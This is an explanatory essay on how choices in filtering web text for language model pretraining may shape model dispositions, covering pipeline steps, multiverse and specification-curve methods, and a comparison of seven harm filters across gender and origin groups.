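# How data filtering choices shape the values and dispositions of language models

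## How training data is filtered and what a model's disposition is

Data filtering removes documents from the text a language model trains on. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and developers train it on trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive that *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts at around 250 billion pages. Developers keep a small part of it. The Allen Institute for AI started from 252.6 billion web pages and trained Olmo 3, its openly documented family of models, on 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

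A data filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents to remove. A pipeline is the full sequence of cleaning steps, including their settings. Developers mostly judge a pipeline by its cost and the resulting model's scores on tests of skill. But the pipeline also determines whose writing the model learns from, which could affect how readily the model refuses a request, deceives, or takes a political side.

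### One page through the pipeline

For example, a thread on a patients' forum might contain forty short posts about living with a cancer drug, some in slang, a few with swearing, and one about sex.

**Text extraction.** Common Crawl stores each web page as HTML, the code that lays it out in a browser, including menus and adverts. An extractor has to pull out the text. Google's C4 and the Allen Institute's Dolma use the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. FineWeb uses trafilatura, which is designed to keep lists, tables and comments. DCLM uses resiliparse, chosen for its speed. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses jusText, which looks for full English sentences and might well lose half the posts in a forum thread.

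In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extractors (trafilatura, resiliparse and jusText) on the same raw pages and passed each output through DCLM's later filters. Only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one extractor. Benchmark scores hardly changed. Over three training runs of a small model, resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. A developer who looks only at such scores will think the extractors are interchangeable, even though they produce largely different sets of pages. The differences also vary by website. On about a quarter of the sites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages.

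Language identification filters use a classifier to estimate how likely text is to be English. The minimum probability for keeping text was 0.99 for C4, 0.65 for RefinedWeb (the corpus behind the Falcon models) and 0.5 for Dolma. These thresholds are not exactly comparable because C4 used a different classifier. Albalak and colleagues note that a lower threshold can offset the classifiers' bias against minority dialects, such as African-American Vernacular English.

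**Length and repetition.** C4's developers dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and deleted every line without closing punctuation, which forum posts often lack. For MassiveText, DeepMind's developers kept pages of 50 to 100,000 words and dropped a page if one repeated line made up more than 30% of it. RefinedWeb's developers deleted individual bad lines and dropped the whole page if the deletions exceeded 5% of its length.

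These crude rules remove much of the data. In Olmo 3, the length rules alone removed 103 billion pages, about 40% of the pool. Yet Albalak and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically compared the many possible rules. The Nemotron-CC team dropped the usual rules for pages that its classifiers had already selected. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that this yielded more data without harming performance.

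**Blocklists.** C4's developers removed any page that contained even one word from a public list of obscenities, so a single post could remove a whole forum thread. The list includes "sex", which *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) found to be among the five entries matched most often in samples of the web. RefinedWeb's developers warned that word lists remove legal and medical text. They checked web addresses instead of page text, using a list of words and a list of banned sites. The developers of ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, wrote a separate word list for each language.

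**Deduplication.** A forum thread may turn up in several crawls or on sites that copy forums. Developers can remove exact copies, near copies or repeated passages. The Olmo 3 team removed all three, reducing 38.7 billion pages to 9.7 billion. Developers also choose how similar two documents must be to count as near copies. The threshold was 80% for MassiveText and 75% for FineWeb.

A **quality classifier** is a model that scores a page by its similarity to text someone chose as good, so the scores depend heavily on that choice. OpenAI's reference texts for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For the first LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. The Olmo 3 team used chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. A patients' forum reads little like an encyclopedia, and perhaps more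 like ELI5. The Olmo 3 team then discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages within each topic and repeated the best-scoring ones up to seven times.

Another way to filter for quality is to train a small model on Wikipedia and keep the paragraphs it predicts well. RefinedWeb and Dolma were deliberately built without a quality classifier. Deciding which text counts as "quality" also involves social judgements. When Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier and applied it to American high-school newspapers, it gave higher scores to those from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas, a result that Albalak and colleagues cite as a warning.

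The last step uses a toxicity classifier to score text for insults, threats, profanity or hatred. A common tool is Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, which returns a score between 0 and 1. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) points out that the tool's documentation recommends a threshold anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals. A filter set at 0.3 could remove a thread with some swearing that a filter set at 0.9 would keep. Dolma's developers trained their own classifier. Jansen and colleagues trained a model on only adult and harmful text, and treated the pages it predicted well as suspect. All 17 well-known models that Longpre and colleagues list had some quality filter applied to their training data, but only four had a toxicity filter.

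### Where filtering happens in training

The steps above belong to pretraining, by far the longest stage, in which the model learns to continue bulk text. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected text. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, 22.5% of them from high-scoring web pages. Much of the rest was synthetic, meaning other models wrote it, and consisted of mathematics problems, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. The Olmo 3 team tested each candidate source separately by mixing 5 billion tokens from it with 5 billion tokens of web text, training briefly on the mixture, and comparing the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. A model that has gone through pretraining and any midtraining is called a base model. It continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

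In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by rewarding it for completing tasks. They filter individual examples at this stage, and because there are far fewer examples than web pages, they can use slower and more expensive methods. Post-training may overwrite or preserve a pretraining filter's effect on the model's behaviour, and researchers cannot tell which by testing base models alone.

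### Disposition, knowledge and ability

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Specialists in AI evaluation often call it a propensity. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a system tends to do, its propensity, from what it can do, its capability. For example, a model has knowledge if it can name the parts of a door lock, and an ability if it can also write a usable guide to picking the lock. Whether it gives the guide to a stranger who has just mentioned a neighbour's door depends on its disposition.

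Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. The standard model of ability is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition they multiply two such curves:

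$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the peak probability of success to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so both miss the best bet even though both may be able to calculate the averages.

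A filter cannot simply improve a model's disposition the way it can improve its arithmetic, because a model that refuses more often may be safer or merely less useful, depending on the requests. Filters can also change ability and disposition together. Text full of abuse may teach a model both to be abusive and to recognise abuse, which is why Longpre and colleagues test the two separately.

### How researchers test a disposition

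The oldest method of measuring disposition is to give the model an opening, let it continue, and have a classifier rate the result. Longpre and colleagues used prompts about gender, race and religion and counted the continuations to which Perspective API gave a high toxicity score. They had filtered the training data with the same tool. That makes the measurement consistent, but the test will miss any kind of toxicity that the filter misses.

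Forced-choice tests don't need a judge. The model reads a situation and picks one of a few actions. Tests of misalignment often offer just two, and the misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the action labelled misaligned. Romero and colleagues built 8,376 forced-choice items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. Each item has an option that serves the stated goal, an option that expresses the tendency, and a third that is wrong for an unrelated reason, so that incompetence can be measured separately. Good items are hard to write. A language model generated these and labelled each with the range of the tendency at which the goal-serving option is correct. A second model, which had not seen the labels, recovered both ends of the range exactly on only 30.5% of the items, and came within one step at both ends on 83.2%.

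Researchers use opinion questionnaires to ask a model survey questions, for instance about politics, and compare its answers with those of people or other models. These questionnaires measure stated preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a recent shift towards measuring revealed preferences, which are the choices a model makes in detailed scenarios.

Refusal tests count how often a model declines. They need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that declines everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic therefore reports over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

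Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize tests of this sort because the average score depends on the choice of situations, the questions are often hypothetical, and scores reflect skill as well as tendency when situations differ in difficulty. The last problem is serious for filtering experiments. A strict filter leaves less text to learn from, and a model that is weaker as a result may pick the "misaligned" answer because it has misread the question.

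### What "arbitrary" means, and what developers disclose

From here on, a choice is arbitrary if competent developers could defend more than one option and those who made it had no evidence about its effect on the outcome in question. An arbitrary choice can still be careful, and experiments are needed to find out how much it matters.

A filtering choice can be well founded for one outcome and arbitrary for another, so any judgment of the choice has to name the outcome. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models to settle its mixture of topics and built a suite of 43 tasks for such decisions, in areas such as mathematics, code and question answering. The mixture is well founded for those skills, but a good score in mathematics is no evidence either way about its effect on honesty or political leaning. The DCLM team chose its extractor for speed, which has even less to do with a model's character.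 Longpre and colleagues found that developers who document their filters rarely explain why they chose them or what effect the filters had.

Many developers do not get as far as documenting them. Stranisci and Hardmeier went through 55 technical reports on English-language models, drawn mainly from six public leaderboards, and looked for any account of how the developers had kept harmful content out of the pretraining data. They sorted what they found into eight strategies:

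- taking text only from authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia
- selecting web documents by a rule of thumb, such as votes on Reddit
- quality classifiers
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other rules
- blocklists of websites
- human evaluators
- an appeal to the developer's own safety policy

No filtering strategy is on record for another ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral. This count slightly overstates the lack of disclosure, since it also includes Alpaca and Zephyr, whose developers fine-tuned other people's models and had no pretraining corpus to filter. Developers of the earliest models in the survey did not consider harmful content. After 2021, when criticism of web-scale corpora had become prominent, several developers published both their filters and their data, but most have since stopped. Google's report on Gemma covers filtering in one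 short paragraph that mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming any.

Documents from 2026 are no more detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* states that public datasets undergo "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering". The corresponding phrase in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card is "including deduplication and classification". Neither phrase includes a threshold or a definition of good text.

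Outsiders cannot trace a leading commercial model's behavior back to its data filters. They can study open corpora and models that researchers train identically except for the data. These experiments can show which dispositions depend on the filter and by how much, and whether the differences survive later training and are larger than chance would produce.

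## Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A researcher who trains one model on filtered web text and another on unfiltered text might find that the first refuses more requests. That result could depend on choices the two models share, such as the text extractor or the deduplication threshold. Multiverse analysis tests this by repeating the study under every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. Psychologists and statisticians developed the method for choices in data analysis, and it needs some adapting for choices about training data.

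### How one honest analysis can mislead

Many statistical tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The convention assumes that they would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers would often have run a different test if the data had been different.

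Let $y$ be the data, $T$ the test, and $\phi$ the choices behind the test, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who fixes $\phi$ in advance computes $T(y;\phi)$, and the p-value has its usual interpretation. A researcher who runs many tests and reports the best one is fishing. Gelman and Loken think the common case is $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one on different data.

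"The Garden of Forking Paths" describes a hypothetical study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the explanation can be that women may be more sensitive to context. Each analysis is reasonable, but each additional one increases the probability of finding a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

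The problem is worst when effects are small and measurements are noisy, as they can be in experiments on small language models. In the comparison of text extractors by Li and colleagues, chance could easily explain the gap in scores.

### Listing and combining the choices

Steegen et al. (*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, 2016) proposed running every reasonable analysis. They applied this to two studies by Kristina Durante and colleagues, who had reported that fertility affects women's religiosity and politics, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. In the first study, of 275 women, the p-value for religiosity was 0.012.

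The first step is to list the choices and the defensible options for each. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, observe that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. Steegen et al. found five in the first study:

- which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile (5 options)
- how to estimate when the next period starts (2)
- whether women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner" count as single, as in a relationship, or not at all (3)
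- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure of cycle length (3)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (2)

Where possible, the options came from earlier papers by Durante and her co-authors, so they were choices that team might really have made.

The number of specifications is the product of the number of options $k_i$ for each of the $m$ choices:

$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{m} k_i = 5 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 180$$

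Sixty of these were inconsistent, which left 120. For example, some used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their periods.

Only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a significant result for religiosity. If fertility had no effect, a 0.05 threshold would produce six significant results on average. The results were less clear in the second study, of 502 women. Between 42% and 57% of the 210 specifications were significant for religiosity, social attitudes, voting and political donations, but only 8% were for economic attitudes. Much of the disagreement came from the ambiguous answer about relationships. For social attitudes, the effect was almost always significant when women who gave that answer counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship.

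Steegen et al. call the remedy "deflating" the multiverse. A clearer survey question about relationships would have removed one choice and cut the 120 specifications to 40. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the data, stops them from choosing in light of the results, but it does not deflate the multiverse because the choices in the plan can still be arbitrary. For a data filter, deflation would require an experiment showing which option is better for the disposition being studied.

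### From many results to one curve

A list of 120 p-values is hard to read. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) instead plots the estimated effects in order of size, with marks below each one showing the choices that produced it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that option probably strongly affects the estimate. The paper includes only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid, and do not duplicate one another.

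Their main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Five choices, including which storms to drop as outliers and what to control for, produced 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, with a median of 1.63 more. Feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 specifications (98.6%), but the effect was statistically significant in only 37.

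An agreement of 98.6% sounds like strong evidence, but every specification uses the same hurricanes and so tends to err in the same direction. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore test the curve as a whole with a permutation test. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between name and deaths and leaves everything else alone. Then they run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeat this 500 times. For a summary statistic $T$, such as the number of significant results, the p-value is essentially the share of the $B$ shuffled datasets that do at least as well as the real one:

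$$p = \frac{\#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{observed}}\}}{B}$$

The results with the real names were not significantly different from those with shuffled names. Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 had at least 37 significant results, so $p = 0.85$. The p-value was 0.459 for the median effect and 0.156 for the share of results with the same sign.

The method can also support a finding. In a well-known experiment, employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. The median gap across 90 specifications was 3.1 percentage points. The gap was significant in 85 of them, and the p-value for that count was below 0.002. All 90 estimates had the same sign, but the p-value for that result alone was 0.125, because estimates from shuffled data often share a sign too.

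In a filtering experiment, ten tests of the same two models are still only one comparison between two training runs, even if all ten results point in the same direction.

Shuffling works when a person or a natural process has assigned the variable at random. For other data, R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis* describes a substitute in which the analyst alters the outcome so that the true effect is zero in every specification, then repeatedly draws random rows and refits every specification on them. Researchers who train their own models can assign the filters at random and shuffle the labels "filtered" and "unfiltered" among the trained models, although having only a handful of models limits the number of distinct shuffles.

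### Dividing the variance among the choices

A curve gives the spread of the results, and variance decomposition attributes that spread to the choices. For a full grid, the total variance $V$ splits into a part for each choice, a part for each pair, and so on:

$$V = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots$$

To get $V_i$, a researcher averages the results for each option of choice $i$ over all the other choices, then takes the variance of those averages. $V_{ij}$ is the additional variance from how choices $i$ and $j$ interact. Dividing each term by $V$ gives its share of the total variance.

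Suppose four models differ only in whether their developers used a quality classifier and a toxicity filter, and have these misalignment rates (the numbers are invented):

| | No toxicity filter | Toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|
| **No quality classifier** | 10% | 14% |
| **Quality classifier** | 12% | 24% |

The overall average is 15%. Models average 11% without the toxicity filter and 19% with it, which is 4 points either side of 15, so the filter contributes a variance of $4^2 = 16$. The averages for the quality classifier are 12% and 18%, so it contributes $3^2 = 9$. Adding the two effects predicts 8%, 16%, 14% and 22%. Each prediction is off by 2 points, so the interaction contributes $2^2 = 4$. The total variance is 29, of which the toxicity filter explains 55%, the quality classifier 31% and the interaction 14%.

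The toxicity filter has an effect of 4 points without the quality classifier and 12 points with it, so an experiment that tested the filter only without the classifier would have found the smaller effect. With only one training run per cell, the seed could account for part of any of these shares.

### 61,440 models of health insurance

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought the method to the study of fairness in machine learning. Others had already used it in machine learning to study training settings. The models in *One Model Many Scores* use American census data to predict whether low-income people under 65 have public health insurance. They are far simpler than language models, but unlike in the hurricane example, almost every specification produces a different model.

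Nine choices give 61,440 specifications:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Predictors to leave out (race, sex, both or neither) | 4 |
| Racial groups to drop from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale numerical variables | 2 |
| How to group ages | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| How to turn categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to split people into training and test sets | 4 |
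| Score at which a prediction counts as "insured" | 3 |

The fairness measure compares how often the model correctly predicts that insured people are insured, and how often it wrongly predicts that uninsured people are insured, across racial groups. The score is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate, where 0 means equal rates and 1 is the worst possible score.

The models' fairness scores covered the full range from 0 to 1 and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19). Many models with similar performance differed greatly in fairness, so a developer who chose among them by accuracy would have had little control over fairness.

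Two choices and their interaction explained most of the variance. The method of splitting people into training and test sets explained 37.5%, the cutoff score 8.1%, and their interaction 31.3%. No other effect explained more than 0.8%. The interaction reversed the ranking of the cutoffs. The strictest one, which treats only the lowest-scoring tenth of people as uninsured, was the least fair on average when the split balanced the two sets by insurance status, but the fairest with any other split. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five seeds and got very similar results.

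The measured importance of the split may be misleading, because the split changes who is in the test set as well as the training set, and so can affect the score without making the model any more or less fair. Some racial groups are also so small (the smallest makes up about 0.01% of the data) that a few people can produce a very large gap. The closest thing in the study to a data filter is dropping racial groups from the training data. One option discards 27% of the data, but this choice is not among the ten largest effects, so on its own it explains at most about 0.5% of the variance. Simson and colleagues do not generalise from this one case about which choices matter.

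In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation, for instance by comparing the largest racial group with everyone else combined, or by testing only on people from Los Angeles. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, and for 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. Someone could therefore make an unfair model look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking".

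A random 1% of the grid's specifications gave almost the same importance for the main choices as the full grid (a correlation of 0.996), but ranked the minor choices poorly. That sample still requires more than 600 models, so the result is of limited use to anyone who can train only ten.

### 960 ways to measure a politician's personality

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study that used a language model to measure personality traits in statements by German politicians. Birkenmaier and Lechner, who ran the original study, compared several methods of detecting these traits and chose DeepSeek-V3 because it scored best on hand-labelled sentences. Using it, they found that politicians from left-leaning parties more often signalled "communion", roughly warmth and concern for others.

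Linde and colleagues varied the classification method, its settings and training data, the sample of sentences, and the final statistical model. Some choices apply only to certain methods, because older classifiers need training data while prompted language models need a prompt instead. They therefore counted the specifications for each type separately, which gave 672 for trained classifiers and 288 for prompted models, or 960 in total.

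Most estimates were in the same direction as the original. Their size depended largely on the classification method, and two language models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave consistently much lower estimates than the other methods. When the sample contained 300 sentences from each party, most of the uncertainty intervals included zero, perhaps because this sample had only 2,100 sentences, compared with 15,000 in the original. A notable gap in the grid is DeepSeek-V3 itself, which Linde and colleagues omitted because they considered commercially hosted models impossible to reproduce.

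Some specifications produced no result. One classifier failed completely in 36 cases, and the language model Teuken gave no usable answer for more than half of the sentences. These failures were unevenly distributed among the parties, which could bias the study's comparison. Tests of disposition have the same weakness. If filtering leaves a model too weak to answer some questions, and researchers drop those questions, the misalignment rate covers only the questions the model could answer.

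### What changes when the choices concern training data

The hurricane specifications all estimate one quantity, the effect of a feminine name on deaths. If $\theta$ is that effect, specification $s$ gives

$$\hat{\theta}_s = \theta + e_s$$

where $e_s$ is its error. There is one true answer, and the spread of the results reflects how poorly the data and methods pin it down.

A pipeline does not estimate anything. It produces a model, and a different pipeline produces a different model with its own disposition. If researchers train a model with pipeline $s$ and seed $r$ and then test it, they measure

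$$\hat{\theta}_{s,r} = \theta_s + u_{s,r} + e_{s,r}$$

where $\theta_s$ is the average disposition of models from that pipeline, $u_{s,r}$ the deviation due to the seed, and $e_{s,r}$ the error of the test. More test questions reduce the last term, and more seeds average out the middle one. The differences between the $\theta_s$ remain however well anyone measures them. They are a fact about development practice: competent developers who start from the same web pages can end up with models of different character.

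The median of a specification curve is a reasonable estimate of an effect's size, but the median across a set of pipelines describes a typical model, which may be of little interest to people who use an atypical one. A scientist who picks the analysis with the best p-value is cheating, whereas a developer can legitimately pick the pipeline whose model behaves best. The developer should then retrain with new seeds, because the best result in a large comparison is usually partly due to chance.

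Random seeds should be treated separately from other analysis choices. In a smaller reanalysis, of friendships in school classes, Linde and colleagues included the seed as one of five choices, alongside others such as how to measure similarity between children. But nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so variation between seeds reflects chance. A study of filters should use that variation to judge whether two pipelines really differ.

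The choices made in testing form an ordinary multiverse, in addition to the one formed by training choices. Researchers can word the questions differently, count a refusal as a good answer or as no answer, or use a different judge. The 28 evaluations by Simson and colleagues show how much such choices can change the score of the same model. Researchers who vary the filter but use only one test may therefore mistake a quirk of that test for an effect of the filter.

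Even a modest set of filtering options produces many possible pipelines. Three text extractors, three thresholds for language identification, three kinds of blocklist (none, words or web addresses), two thresholds for removing near-duplicates, three quality classifiers and three toxicity settings make 486 combinations, and each needs at least one training run. An experiment that varies one or two of these choices and fixes the rest can show that a choice matters under those fixed settings, but not whether the effect would be the same with a different extractor or classifier.

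### Are all specifications equally justified?

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that it can mix good analyses with bad ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), whose scheme Linde and colleagues adopt, classify choices by whether the options are equally good. If they are, as with two equally valid measures of the same thing, they belong in one multiverse. If one option is better on theoretical or statistical grounds, researchers should leave out the worse ones, which only add bias or noise. If nobody knows whether the options are equally good, researchers should run separate multiverses.

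Ignoring this advice can make findings look more fragile than they are. Linde and colleagues cite a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications that reported widely varying results. Katrin Auspurg reanalysed it and found that much of the variation came from specifications that made no sense once the research question was precise. It is just as easy to make findings look too robust. Someone could drop a single unremarkable observation from a huge dataset, repeat this a million times with different observations, and present the million nearly identical results as proof of robustness.

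Steegen et al. had already accepted that some options may be better than others. They argued that a multiverse should include every plausible option, not just the most plausible, and omit the alternatives only when one option is clearly the best. Simonsohn and colleagues expect experts to disagree about which specifications are valid, and think a curve can show whether the disagreement matters. Critics of the hurricane study, for example, objected to how it handled outliers and storm damage. The curve made it largely unnecessary to settle that dispute, because the effect was usually not significant even under the study's original choices on both points.

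In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman doubt that sorting options by equivalence is practical. They expect the "nobody knows" category to be common, and warn that researchers might decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their conclusion. In their view, what a multiverse should include depends on its purpose. If it is meant to criticise a study, it can include anything the original researchers might plausibly have done, but if it is meant to settle a question, all its specifications need to address that question.

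Linde and colleagues faced this difficulty. By the logic of the original study, DeepSeek-V3 was the best classifier, so they should have excluded the others. They kept them because a classifier with a good average score can still make more mistakes about some parties than others, which would distort the result. Likewise, a data-filtering pipeline's higher benchmark scores don't justify excluding other pipelines from a study of disposition.

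The objection is also weaker for training data. A bad analysis gives a misleading estimate, but the behaviour of a model trained with a crude pipeline is still good evidence about that pipeline. C4's blocklist rule, for example, is hard to defend today, but developers used it, and a model trained on C4 shows its effects. The sensible criterion for including a pipeline is whether a competent developer would use it. Published pipelines supply candidates, much as Durante's earlier papers supplied alternative analysis choices for Steegen et al.

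The objection still rules out treating the share of specifications that produce a result as the probability of that result. If 80% of the pipelines in a grid produce a cautious model, a cautious model is not necessarily 80% likely, because the researcher decided how many pipelines of each kind to include. Adding ten toxicity thresholds between 0.30 and 0.40 would change the percentage and the median without adding much information. The range is less sensitive to such additions, but a single unusual pipeline or seed can set either end of it.

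## Seven harm filters applied to the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven harm filters on the same web pages to test whether they remove much the same text. If they do, it hardly matters which one a developer picks. The study trained no models, so its results show which text the filters remove, but not how a model trained on the remaining text would behave. Comparing the removed text is still a sensible place to start, because a filter can change a model's disposition only through the text it removes.

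Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot and kept the English pages, leaving about 103,000 documents in each. Software picked out people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender, birthplace and occupation. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. They sorted these people by gender and by origin, Western or "post-colonial". The post-colonial group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

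The first two filters are word lists: the Shutterstock list, which C4's developers used, and a refined version of HateBase, a list of hateful terms. The next three are toxicity classifiers: Perspective API, Profanity Check (used for the Pile, an open corpus from 2020) and Dolma's classifier, built with the FastText tool. The last two are quality classifiers, which some developers have relied on to keep out harmful text. One learned to tell Wikipedia articles from random web pages. The other used OpenWebText, an imitation of OpenAI's WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to.

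The filters removed these shares of each group's mentions:

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity Check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
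| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality (WebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The highest removal rate is about 400 times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from the filters' settings rather than their type. Stranisci and Hardmeier set the threshold for Perspective API and Profanity Check at 0.8, and a lower one would have removed more. Developers can also choose what share of documents to remove and set the threshold to match. For its open multilingual model, *Apertus* (2025) removed the 5% of documents in each language that its classifier scored as most toxic.

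The effect of a word list also depends on how much text each match removes. In this experiment, a match removed one sentence, whereas C4's developers removed the whole page. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published C4 both with and without its word list. The list removed 8% of pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), presumably because long pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

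### How much the filters agree

The Shutterstock word list most often matched sexual words such as "porn" and "nude", so filtering with it mostly removes sexual text. HateBase's most frequent matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", so filtering with it removes some racist and misogynistic text, but also histories of slavery and many wedding announcements.

The toxicity classifiers supposedly all look for the same thing, so their disagreement is more surprising. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity Check flagged 2,155. Only 35.8% of FastText's sentences were also among Profanity Check's, which is about 948 sentences. The number flagged by at least one of the two is therefore

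$$2{,}649 + 2{,}155 - 948 = 3{,}856$$

and the share flagged by both is

$$\frac{948}{3{,}856} \approx 25\%$$

The two classifiers differ slightly in strictness, but that explains little of their disagreement. If FastText had flagged everything Profanity Check did plus some extra sentences, the overlap would have been 2,155 out of 2,649, or 81%. A developer who switched from FastText to Profanity Check would restore 1,701 sentences to the corpus and remove 1,207 others.

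Perspective API flagged only 459 sentences. Profanity Check also flagged 90% of these, and FastText flagged 77%. The three tools seem to overlap on the most blatant text and differ on the rest, which makes up most of what Profanity Check and FastText remove.

Human readers often disagree with all of the filters. In a follow-up study, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The study used four filters: the two word lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. One such sentence, flagged by Dolma's classifier, explains how someone examines a wart by scraping off a little skin. An advert for cannabis sweets passed all four filters.

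The 88.5% probably overstates how often the filters are wrong in general, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The figure is also based on the judgments of only two students. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance, since both wanted to keep most sentences.

### Quality classifiers and harmful text

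Several developers have used quality classifiers in the hope that text resembling Wikipedia or popular web pages would be free of abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked this by counting how many of the sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers passed the quality classifiers. The Wikipedia classifier kept 90.5% of them according to the paper's table, or 93.5% according to its text, and the WebText classifier kept 69.3%.

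These numbers look worse next to the share of all sentences that survived, which was 85% for the Wikipedia classifier and 55% for the WebText classifier. A filter that removed sentences at random would keep harmful and harmless ones at the same rate. Both classifiers kept the harmful ones at a higher rate, so flagged sentences became more concentrated in what remained:

$$\frac{90.5}{85} \approx 1.06 \qquad \frac{69.3}{55} = 1.26$$

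After filtering with the WebText classifier, a given amount of text contains about a quarter more flagged sentences than before. Some of the increase may be harmless, because HateBase flags the phrase "married to", which is common in encyclopedia biographies, and news reports on crime or racism could easily trigger the other filters. Even so, developers probably can't rely on a quality classifier to filter out toxic text.

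### Mentions of women and men

Western women lost the largest share of their mentions under four of the five word lists and toxicity classifiers, and post-colonial women did under the fifth, HateBase. Under the quality classifiers, a group of men lost the largest share. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women.

Most of the filters removed a larger share of mentions of Western women than of post-colonial men, but HateBase did the reverse by a small margin. For Perspective API, the gap between 0.13% and 0.11% amounts to about five mentions of Western women per sample, which could be chance. The gaps are much clearer for FastText, Profanity Check and the Shutterstock list.

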